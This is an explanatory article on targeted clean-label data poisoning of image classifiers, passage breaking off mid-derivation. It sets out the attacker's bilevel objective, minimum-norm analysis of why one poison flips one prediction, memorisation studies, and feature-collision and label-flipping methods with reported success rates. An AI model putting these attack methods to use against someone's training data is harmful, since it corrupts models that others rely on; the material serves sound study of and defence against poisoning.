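# How data poisoning causes the misclassification of a single chosen input

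## What is targeted data poisoning, and what must an explanation of it account for?

Targeted data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds a small number of training examples so that a model trained on them gives one particular input a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. The attacker does not change that input. On nearly everything else the model performs as well as an unpoisoned model, so ordinary testing does not reveal the attack. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. Someone who can tamper with a few of its training images wants it to pass one specific bag as safe. The system does well in validation and goes into service, and it shows no sign of the attack until it misclassifies that bag.

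### Training, loss and feature space

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each class, and its prediction is the most probable class. Training adjusts the weights using labelled examples. For each example, a loss function measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9. The training loss is the average loss over the whole training set.

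Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. The gradient holds one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves all the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats this step many thousands of times, using a small random batch of examples each time. A training example can affect the finished model only by contributing to these gradients.

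A deep network computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before. The final layer receives a list of activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in feature space. This layer is a linear classifier, so it separates the classes in feature space with flat surfaces. The decision boundary between two classes is the surface where they get equal scores. Since the earlier layers determine an input's point and the final layer determines the boundary, a prediction can change because the point moved across the boundary, the boundary moved past the point, or both moved.

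### Who controls what

The attacker picks a target, which is a single unaltered test input, and a poison class, which is the wrong label the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker then alters or adds training examples, called poisons, and the victim trains a model on the resulting data in the normal way. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) and most later papers count an attack as a success only if the model gives the target the poison class, so any other wrong label is a failure.

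Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows, and their success rates are hard to compare without knowing those assumptions. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture of the victim's network but not its random starting weights, the batch order or the random crops and flips applied to images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, assume the attacker knows the pretrained network and its weights but not the victim's other training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, also let the attacker know the clean training set and the training scheme, to measure the strongest possible threat.

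Whether the attacker controls the labels matters more than any of this. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the content of the poisons, and so slightly that a human reviewer would still give each one its original label. For example, a photo of a dog with a few imperceptibly altered pixels would still be labelled "dog". This suits situations where someone else labels the data. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could leave such images on the web and wait for a data-collection bot to pick them up.

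The poison budget is the number of poisons divided by the size of the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so a budget of 1% means 500 images. Some attackers add poisons to the training set, while others replace clean examples with altered versions. Xu and colleagues note that replacement makes the attack noticeably easier because it also removes clean data.

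How much of the network the victim trains also matters. In last-layer training, the victim freezes a pretrained network and trains only a new final classifier on top, so feature space stays fixed. In full training, every layer changes, starting from either pretrained weights (a warm start) or random ones (from scratch). The term "fine-tuning" is ambiguous. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses it for training only the classifier, whereas the fine-tuned networks of Huang and colleagues also changed in their feature-extracting layers.

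Several related attacks have similar names. A backdoor attack makes a model misclassify any input containing a trigger pattern, such as a small patch, so the attacker must alter the test input as well as the training data. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that this usually shows up in routine performance figures. An evasion attack fools an already trained model by altering only the test input, which is then called an adversarial example.

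### The attack as two nested problems

Geiping and colleagues pose the attacker's task as one minimisation nested inside another. For a single target, and in slightly simpler notation than theirs, it reads:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(w^{*}(\Delta)\big), \qquad \text{where } w^{*}(\Delta) \text{ minimises } \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\Delta) \text{ over } w$$

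The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w) = \ell\big(f_w(x^t),\,y^p\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\Delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\Delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$ when its weights are $w$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. The target is $x^t$ and the poison class is $y^p$. The training set has $N$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the attacker's change to example $i$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted changes. $\Delta_i$ must be zero for examples the attacker doesn't control, and in the rest no pixel may shift by more than a fixed amount, typically 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The weights $w^{*}(\Delta)$ minimize the training loss given the attacker's changes.

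The victim chooses weights to minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ on data that includes the poisons. The attacker tries to minimise the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, which is the error on the target $x^t$ when the poison class is treated as the correct answer, but can change only the poisons, not the weights. The victim never computes the adversarial loss because they have no reason to single out $x^t$ and don't know which wrong label to test.

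Huang and colleagues showed that poisoning can change the adversarial loss without visibly changing accuracy. They trained 72 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data, 72 with a poison budget of 0.5% and 72 with a budget of 5%, all with the same photograph of a bird as the target and "dog" as the poison class. The accuracy curves for the training set and for held-out images were indistinguishable between the groups. The adversarial loss, which in this experiment is below zero when the network classifies the target as a dog, rose to about 12 in the clean models and fell to about −6 in the models with 5% poisons. In those with 0.5%, it stayed around zero, with some models above and some below.

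Both levels of the problem are minimisations, so the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classes the targeted attack as a "min-min" problem. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to raise the error on the same kind of data on which the victim tries to lower it, so their aims conflict. In a targeted attack, their aims need not conflict, because a network can fit its training set and still misclassify one input outside it. The attacker only has to bring about that combination.

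Finding the best poisons is hard because the adversarial loss depends on them only through the weights that training produces. To learn how changing a pixel would affect the target, the attacker has to work out how it would affect the whole course of training. For older and simpler models, the attacker can solve the victim's training problem exactly and differentiate the solution. For a deep network, the direct method is to trace the derivative back through every training step (about 100,000 in the setting of Huang and colleagues), and numerical errors build up.

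Training also has no single solution to differentiate. Most methods for nested problems assume that the inner problem has a unique solution, as *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) points out, but a network with more weights than its data can determine has a continuum of equally good solutions. Which one training reaches depends on details the attacker does not know, such as the random start and the order of the batches.

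Depth is only one source of the difficulty. Nested problems of this type are NP-hard even when the outer function is linear and the inner one quadratic, according to *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019), meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them in reasonable time. Working attacks therefore use approximations. Some place poisons close to the target in a fixed feature space (feature collision), and some imitate the gradient that the target would produce (gradient matching). Huang and colleagues look only two training steps ahead and average over 24 partly trained networks. These approximations succeed, so an attacker does not need near-optimal poisons, and the hardness of the exact problem does little to protect the victim.

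### From a mislabelled copy to clean labels

Suppose the attacker may insert anything at all. The simplest attack is then to add the target itself to the training set with the poison class as its label. Geiping and colleagues use this case to motivate their method, and the nested problem almost disappears in it. The training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\Big),$$

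where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on clean example $i$. The adversarial loss is now one of the terms that the victim is minimising. Since no term can be negative, the adversarial loss can be at most $N+1$ times the training loss, and if training drives the average far enough towards zero, the target must take the wrong label. "Far enough" is very far. With 50,000 clean examples, the average has to fall below roughly 0.000014 before this argument alone guarantees that the poison class gets more than half the probability. But the copy also works more directly, because every pass through the data includes a gradient step computed on the target with its wrong label.

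Deep networks can fit such exceptions, apparently with little effect on their other predictions. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels randomised. Removing a few neurons was enough to change its prediction on a mislabelled training image. Removing them also reduced accuracy on the remaining training data less than removing the neurons that mattered for a correctly labelled image.

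Wrong labels can cause the misclassification even when the target is not in the training data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change only labels. In a collection of handwritten digits, it finds a "0" that a linear classifier would read as a "4" if two of the thousands of training labels were changed, both on other images of "0". (The paper also proves that deciding whether fewer than a given number of label changes would suffice is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers.) This attack is still fairly intuitive, because a classifier that fits wrong labels on digits resembling the target also misreads the target.

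Controlling the labels makes the attack so easy that, as NIST notes, researchers mostly study the clean-label version, in which every label looks correct to a human. This version is harder to explain intuitively because the target is not in the training set and no term of the training loss refers to it. For example, the poisons may be pictures of dogs labelled "dog". The trained model is no worse at telling dogs from birds in general, but it classifies the target, a picture of a bird, as a dog.

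Geiping and colleagues note that, without a limit on how much the pixels may change, the best poison for their method is an image identical to the target that keeps the label of the poison class. A clean-label poison can therefore be seen as a tightly restricted imitation of this mislabelled copy. It has to affect the weights much as the copy would while looking like something else.

### The observations to explain

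Targeted poisoning barely changes a model's accuracy on inputs other than the chosen one. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 attacks on a last-layer classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. All succeeded, yet accuracy on the test images, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and at most 0.4. Huang and colleagues, who trained models from scratch, saw a noticeable effect on overall accuracy only when they poisoned 10% of the data.

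An attack can succeed with very few poisons. The dog-and-fish attacks each used one poison in a training set of about 1,800 images. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training data and succeeded in 80% of attempts against networks trained from scratch.

Poisons can also work on networks trained from new random starting weights. Geiping and colleagues test each set of poisons on eight freshly initialised networks whose starting weights played no part in preparing it, and on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget they report a 90% success rate for ResNet-18, a common architecture. An explanation therefore cannot rely on the peculiarities of one set of weights. But Huang and colleagues found that poisons prepared on a single network tended to suit that network at that moment of its training and failed on others, so they averaged over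 many networks. Changing the architecture can lower the success rate far more than changing the starting weights. In a stricter benchmark, poisons that Geiping and colleagues prepared on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against new ResNet-18 networks and 8% of the time against a different architecture, VGG11.

Finally, some targets are much easier to attack than others. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack worked every time in 58.67% of combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. The target's class does not explain this variation, since all 100 were aeroplanes. Huang and colleagues had already found similar variation with a different attack, and concluded that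 success depends more on the specific target image than on the pairing of its class with the poison class.

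## How can one prediction change while overall accuracy stays the same?

Test accuracy is an average over thousands of inputs, so one error barely changes it. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and a model that misclassifies one more of them loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Chance differences between training runs are much larger. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 100 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points, or 28 images in 10,000. In a real attack, the target is usually not in the victim's test set, so misclassifying it has no effect on measured accuracy.

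This arithmetic explains why the victim doesn't notice the error, but not why the poisons cause so few other errors. All of a network's predictions depend on the same weights, so changing the weights enough to reverse one prediction might well disturb many more. For one simple model, linear regression with more weights than training examples, an exact formula gives the effect of an added example on every prediction.

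### The effect of one added example

A linear model gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by its weight. With two classes, +1 and −1, the sign of the score is the predicted class. Of the many weight vectors that fit every training label exactly, the minimum-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared weights.

Ordinary training tends to find this solution. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, note that gradient descent on the squared error converges to it. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) adds the condition that training starts from suitable weights, such as all zeros.

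The span of the training data is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding the training inputs. Any input $x$ splits into a part inside the span and a part $x'$ outside it, at right angles to every training input. Suppose the model has minimum-norm weights $w_0$, and the attacker adds a poison $p$ with label $y$. The residual $r = y - w_0 \cdot p$ is the gap between that label and the score the model already gives the poison. The new weights follow in four steps:

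1. The old weights $w_0$ lie inside the span. A part outside it would make them longer without changing any training score.
2. Write the new weights as $w_0 + v$. They must still fit the old examples, so $v$ must be at right angles to all of them and therefore lies outside the span.
3. The new weights must also fit the poison, so $v \cdot p = r$. Only the part of $p$ outside the span contributes to this product, so $v \cdot p' = r$.
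4. Since $w_0$ and $v$ are at right angles, the squared length of the new weights is $\|w_0\|^2 + \|v\|^2$. The shortest solution therefore has the shortest possible $v$, which points along $p'$ and equals $r\,p'/\|p'\|^2$.

The score of any input $x$ then changes by

$$v \cdot x \;=\; r\,\frac{x' \cdot p'}{\|p'\|^2} \;=\; r\,\frac{\|x'\|}{\|p'\|}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x'$ and $p'$. *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) reaches the same weight update by matrix algebra. The derivation requires that $p'$ is not zero. If the poison lies entirely inside the span, the old examples already fix its score, and no weights can fit a different label as well.

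Old training examples have no part outside the span, so their scores do not change. The poison's score changes by exactly $r$, and the score of a target with nearly the same outside part changes by nearly as much. Other inputs' scores change little if their outside part is short or nearly perpendicular to the poison's. In high dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 0.03.

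A poison's effect also depends on its residual. If the model already scores a photo of a dog as a dog, the residual is near zero, and training on the photo changes almost nothing. An effective clean-label poison needs a large residual, so the model must score it as some other class before training on it.

### An example in three dimensions

In a small example, the training set has one clean point, (1, 0, 0), labelled +1. The minimum-norm weights are also (1, 0, 0), so the model gives a target at (0.6, 0.8, 0) a score of 0.6 and puts it in class +1. The attacker adds a poison point at (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), labelled −1. The model already scores this point at 0.6, so the residual is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6.

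The span here is the first axis, so the outside part of an input is its second and third coordinates. This part is (0, 0.8, 0.1) for the poison, with squared length 0.65, and (0, 0.8, 0) for the target. Their inner product is 0.64. The target's score therefore changes by −1.6 × 0.64/0.65, or about −1.575, and falls to −0.975.

| Input | Coordinates | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
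| Clean training point | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poison | (0.6, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Target | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | −0.975 |
| Ordinary input | (0.9, 0.05, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The ordinary input has an outside part of (0, 0.05, 0.4), and the inner product of this with the poison's outside part is only 0.08. Its score falls by about 0.2 and stays positive. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score, so this drop does not affect it. Both models fit their training data perfectly, but other weights would also fit the same two points.

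The damage can also spread to other inputs. Suppose the target is instead (0.99, 0.1, 0), much closer to the clean point, and the poison is (0.99, 0.1, 0.05). The attack still works, taking the target from 0.99 to about −0.60. But the poison's outside part now has a squared length of only 0.0125, so fitting the label −1 requires a very large change to the weights. The ordinary input from the table falls from 0.90 to about −3.08, so the model misclassifies it too. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) shows that, in general, fitting the extra example adds $r^2/\|p'\|^2$ to the squared length of the weights. This increase is about 3.9 in the first version of the example and about 317 in the second.

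A local effect therefore depends on directions in weight space that the clean data do not constrain. In ordinary regression with more examples than weights, there are usually no such directions, so the fitted model is a compromise between the labels. With $d$ weights and $n$ examples, adding a typical example changes even its own score by only about $d/n$ of its residual, which is about 1% for 16 weights and 1,400 examples.

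A model with many free directions can still be accurate on average, even if some training labels are wrong. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) divides the minimum-norm solution into a component that predicts and a component that fits the leftover errors in the training labels. Under suitable conditions on the data, the second component adds little to the average error on new inputs. But that average can stay low even when the error at one chosen input is large.

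### From linear models to deep networks

The same formula covers many non-linear models. A kernel is a function $k(x,z)$ that measures the similarity of two inputs, and it equals the inner product of two lists of features computed from them. The lists may be infinitely long, since the model only ever needs their inner products. A kernel model is linear in these features, so the derivation above carries over with features in place of coordinates. The change at $x$ becomes

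$$r\,\frac{k_n(x,p)}{k_n(p,p)}, \qquad k_n(x,z) = k(x,z) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z).$$

Here $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of existing training inputs, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ contains the similarities between $x$ and each of those inputs. The function $k_n$ is the similarity that remains after accounting for the existing data, and it corresponds to $x' \cdot p'$. *Sequential design of experiments for estimating percentiles of black-box functions* (2016) states this update for Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose average prediction equals a kernel model's prediction.

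With the common kernel $\exp(-\|x-z\|^2/2)$ and a poison far from all the clean data, the prediction for a target at distance 0.1 from the poison changes by 99.5% of the residual, while the prediction for an input at distance 3 changes by about 1%. Clean data near either input would change these numbers. The leftover similarity depends on where the training inputs are and not on their labels, as *Make the most of what you have* (2025) points out for the uncertainty of such a model. The existing labels therefore affect the change in a prediction only through the residual.

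A model that doesn't fit its labels exactly is less sensitive to a single poison. *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (2025) gives the update for labels with random noise, which has the noise variance added to the denominator. If this variance equals $k_n(p,p)$, a single poison has half the effect it would have without noise. Repeating the poison $m$ times divides the added variance by $m$, so an attacker can recover most of the lost effect by adding copies.

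A deep network has no fixed kernel, but a single training step on it follows a similar rule. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, show that a small gradient step on example $p$ changes the network's output at $x$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\;\big\langle \nabla_w f(x),\, \nabla_w f(p)\big\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\partial\ell/\partial f$ is the rate at which the loss on $p$ changes with the output at $p$. The inner product of the two gradients takes the place of the kernel. It is large when the outputs at $x$ and $p$ depend on the weights in similar ways. He and Su find that, in a network with one hidden layer, the inner product grows with the share of hidden units that both inputs activate.

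On two artificial datasets, they also compared the distance between two points of the same class with how much a step on one changed the output at the other. In non-linear networks the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so the effect faded steadily with distance. In linear networks of the same size they were only −0.48 and −0.14. A later study, *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), found that this stronger effect on related inputs appears very early in training, long before accuracy levels off.

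The weak correlations for linear networks fit the formula, in which the effect depends on the inner product, not distance. In the three-dimensional example, an input at (0, 8, 1) is far from the poison, but its score would change by −16, ten times as much as the poison's own score. Non-linearity can prevent such a large change far from the poison, because distant inputs activate different units.

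The analogy between deep networks and kernels is limited. A network's gradients change during training, so its measure of similarity changes too, partly in response to the labels. When He and Su used their similarity measures to sort images into finer groups, such as cats and dogs within "mammal", trained weights gave better results than random ones. A network trained with cross-entropy also never fits its data exactly, because the loss can't reach zero with finite weights. And while the minimum-norm update leaves every old training score unchanged, a gradient step on one example can change the scores of others, which later steps then have to correct. The formula shows how an effect can be local, but it can't be used to predict how local the effect will be in a particular network.

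### Predictions that depend on one rare example

Ordinary datasets contain single examples that decide the prediction on one test input. Feldman and Zhang, who looked for such examples, define memorisation of a training example as how much less likely the network is to give that example its label when the example is left out of training. They define the training example's influence on a test example as how much less likely the network is to classify the test example correctly when the training example is left out.

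Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, because leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs. For each training example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They then selected pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

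On ImageNet, 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set) appeared in such pairs, and 1,298 of them depended this strongly on just one training image. On CIFAR-100, 888 test images (8.88%) appeared in such pairs, and 774 of them depended on just one. The pairs with the highest influence were mostly near-duplicates or photos taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and their images were usually similar but not from the same set of photos.

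Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost, and the other 9,112 accounted for 0.16. So even with about a thousand training images removed at once, nearly all the lost accuracy was on the test images that depended on them.

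According to the long tail theory, many natural images belong to rare types that appear only once or twice in the training set, and a network can classify these types only by memorising those few examples. During training, a rare but correct example can be indistinguishable from a mislabelled one, so a network that fits the first will also fit the second. A poison can exploit this. The experiment is only indirect evidence about attacks, because it measured the helpful influence of unaltered images.

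Most of this memorisation happens below the final layer. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features and trained 4,000 new final layers on random subsets. Only 38 training examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. They conclude that the frozen features had already placed memorised examples close to others of their class, so the new classifier had little left to memorise. The final layer also had only about 2,000 weights per class for 35,000 training images, which left few of the free directions used in the minimum-norm formula and probably contributed to the drop.

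### How few examples support a prediction

Most predictions depend on more than one training example, but often on surprisingly few. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how many CIFAR-10 training images they had to remove before networks misclassified a given test image. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set. For each test image, they fitted a datamodel, a linear formula that predicts a network's margin on that image from the training images used to train it. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error.

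The datamodel assigns a weight to every training image. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest weights, in groups of 10 to 1,280, and trained 20 new networks each time. They estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, then added 20% for safety. When they removed these larger sets, 92% of the test images had a negative average margin.

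For about half of the test images, removing roughly 200 to 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough to flip the prediction (the paper gives both 200 and 250). For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. These are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. The best of the other methods for choosing which images to remove needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions.

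Changing labels is more powerful than removing images. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues relabeled the most important training images as the wrong class that scored highest on that test image. For half of the test images, changing 35 labels, or 0.07% of the training set, was enough to cause a misclassification. An attacker who wants the model to predict a less plausible wrong class would probably need to change more.

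These interventions are unlikely to reduce overall accuracy much. In the same study, networks trained on a random three quarters of CIFAR-10 reached 91.77% accuracy, compared with 93.00% for the full set, so removing 12,500 random images lowered accuracy by 1.23 percentage points. Ilyas and colleagues did not choose their 250 images at random, but they chose them for their effect on one test image, and 250 is only a fiftieth of 12,500.

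Text classifiers show the same sensitivity, though not on every task. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a search for a set of training texts whose removal reverses a prediction. The search found such a set for about 80% of test examples in a movie review dataset but only about 10% in an essay dataset. For many predictions, including some made with high confidence, removing a few tens of texts reversed the result. In one case, removing a single text was enough, and it resembled the test text only superficially.

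### Label changes in linear classifiers

For simpler models, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) reports that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction. The method applies to two-class models with a convex loss, meaning that training has no misleading local minima. It did not always succeed when Gupta and colleagues ran it on 15 datasets in their November 2025 study. It found a set of points that flipped the prediction for every test point in only two of the datasets, and on handwritten digits it succeeded for 8% of test points.

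Gupta and colleagues measure a slightly different quantity, the smallest number of label changes after which at least one linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the attacker's chosen wrong label. The "0" that becomes a "4" after two label changes comes from a task with 1,404 training digits, each described by 16 numbers. For some other digits in the collection, one change is enough.

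Computing this number exactly is too slow for large datasets, so the study calculates upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, Gupta and colleagues add many copies of the target with the wrong label, train a classifier, and count the original training examples it misclassifies. If the attacker changes those examples' labels to match the classifier's predictions, the classifier fits the new data perfectly. The average upper bound was about 11 labels for the digits, 2,542 of 80,136 (3%) for census records, and 3,548 of 11,200 (32%) for loan applications. The lower bounds were often close to zero, so the true numbers may be much smaller than the upper bounds.

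Even when a classifier exists that fits the altered labels and misclassifies the target, training may not find it. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels in their computed sets and trained new classifiers in the ordinary way, these mislabeled the target in only 17% of cases for the digits and 33% for the census records. The success rate exceeded 90% on eight datasets, but on all of them the computed sets contained more than a tenth of the training labels.

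These datasets all have far more examples than features, so a linear classifier cannot easily make an exception for one input. Changing more labels did not help the attacker either. On the census records, Gupta and colleagues relabelled two and four times as many examples as the upper bound, choosing the extra ones at random. Accuracy fell sharply, but the target was no more likely to be misclassified.

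## What happens when only the last layer is retrained?

Shafahi and colleagues note that last-layer training is common in industry when labelled data is limited. Before the victim starts training, an attacker with a copy of the frozen network can compute where any image will lie in feature space, because that space stays fixed. The attacker can therefore design a poison to lie next to the target.

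### Feature collision

Let $\phi(x)$ be the position of image $x$ in feature space. The attacker chooses a target $x^t$ and a base image $b$, which is an ordinary image of the poison class. The poison $p$ is the image $x$ that minimises

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance to the target in feature space, and the second is the squared distance to the base image in pixels. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If both terms are small, a human sees the base image and labels it correctly, but the classifier receives almost the same activations as it would for the target.

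Shafahi and colleagues start from the base image and repeat two steps. They change the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's, then move the result part of the way back towards the base image. They stop after 1,000 rounds or when the feature distance falls below 3 units, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images.

Such an image can exist partly because the network discards most of its input. Inception v3, the network in this experiment, reduces an image of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers, to 2,048 activations, so very many images share nearly the same features. That doesn't guarantee that one of them looks like the base image, but deep networks are also very sensitive to some small pixel changes, which is why adversarial examples exist. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang,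 2017) measured this sensitivity on altered training images for the same network. The alterations moved the images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when both were measured in pixels, but by about as much as that average distance when both were measured in feature space.

### Why the boundary turns

A classifier trained only on clean data gives the poison the target's class, because their features nearly coincide. The poison's label is the poison class, so its loss is high. The victim's training can't lower this loss by moving the poison, since the features are frozen, and has to change the boundary instead. (When every layer trains, the network can move the poison away from the target, and a single poison fails.)

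This large error, like the residual in the minimum-norm formula, gives the poison an unusually strong effect on training. With two classes and cross-entropy, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. That probability is 0.01 for a clean image classified correctly with 99% confidence and 0.99 for a poison misclassified with 99% confidence.

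In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) experimented with poisons made from images of dresses with coats faintly overlaid on them. They found that these poisons had larger gradients than clean images, especially in a network that had already learned the clean data. When they limited the size of each example's gradient and added noise, the one-poison attack no longer caused the target to be misclassified.

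When only the last layer trains, the inner product of gradients that determines the effect of a step is the inner product of the two images' feature vectors. A step on the poison therefore raises the target's score for the poison class almost as much as it raises the poison's own. Steps on clean images can undo the unwanted changes to those images' scores. The target isn't in the training set, so only steps on clean images with similar features can correct its score.

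The boundary is perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector, so it turns when that vector changes direction. Suppose that after training the poison lies on its labelled side, at a distance $m$ from the boundary. Every point less than $m$ away from the poison must then be on the same side, so the attack succeeds if the feature distance between poison and target is less than $m$. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives this condition. If the poison only just crosses the boundary, the target may remain on the other side, but cross-entropy continues to fall as $m$ grows, so training tends to increase $m$.

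Shafahi and colleagues measured how far the decision boundary turned, using the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned classifiers. The angle averaged 23 degrees, and most of the turn occurred in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data). They infer that the attack may work even if the victim's training settings are poor.

The weight vector can turn by 23 degrees while the classifier loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, because in 2,048 dimensions it can turn towards directions in which the clean images hardly vary. In the minimum-norm model, where a poison leaves the scores of the clean training images unchanged, a turn of 23 degrees requires an added vector 42% as long as the old weights. This is only an illustration, because the real classifier used a different loss, but Koh and Liang also observed that their attack moved training images in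 directions of low variance.

Some of the 23 degrees may not be due to the poison. The final layer started from random weights, and training barely changes them in directions where the data do not vary. Two clean classifiers with different starting weights could therefore also point in somewhat different directions.

### The dog-and-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues attacked 1,099 targets, using one poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. The clean training data consisted of 900 dogs and 900 fish from ImageNet, and the targets were 698 other dogs and 401 other fish. After 100 epochs of training, the classifiers assigned the targets to the poison's class with a median confidence of 99.6%. The success rate was still 100% when no pixel in the poison image could differ from the base image by more than 2 levels out of 255.

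Koh and Liang had already attacked the same frozen network on the same task. Their method estimates how a small change to each pixel of a training image would affect the loss on the target after retraining. It then changes the pixels in the direction that most increases that loss, retrains, and repeats up to 100 times. By altering one of the 1,800 training images, they reversed the prediction on 335 of 591 targets (57%). With two altered images they reversed 77%, and with ten they reversed all but one.

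The difference between 57% and 100% doesn't show how much better feature collision is, because the two studies set different rules for the attack. Koh and Liang required the altered image to be identical to the original after rounding to the usual 256 levels per colour, which is stricter than allowing a change of 2 levels. They also altered an image already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one.

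Shafahi and colleagues attribute their 100% success rate to the final layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801, including the poison). The layer can then fit the poison and still classify every clean training image correctly, provided that no feature vectors are redundant. They don't expect a 100% success rate in general.

In a larger dataset this is no longer guaranteed, and the classifier with the lowest training loss may leave the poison on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Koh and Liang likewise expected attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

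However, an attack can succeed without the guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cats to the training data, for a total of 2,700 clean images, and attacked 100 targets with one poison each. All the attacks succeeded. They explain this by multiplying the 2,048 features by the number of classes, which gives 6,144 weights. That count overstates the freedom to fit the data, because extra classes also add conditions, since each example must score higher for its own class than for every other class. A more likely explanation is that the features already separated the three animals well, which left enough freedom to fit one exception.

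### Several poisons around the target

A poison's features rarely match the target's exactly, and the match gets worse if the victim uses a different network from the one the attacker prepared it on. Zhu and colleagues therefore place several poisons around the target. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features,

$$\phi(x^t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\phi(p_j), \qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j = 1 .$$

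A linear classifier gives a point $z$ the score $s(z)=w\cdot z+a$, where a positive score means the poison class. Since the weights $c_j$ add up to 1,

$$s(\phi(x^t))=\sum_j c_j\,s(\phi(p_j)).$$

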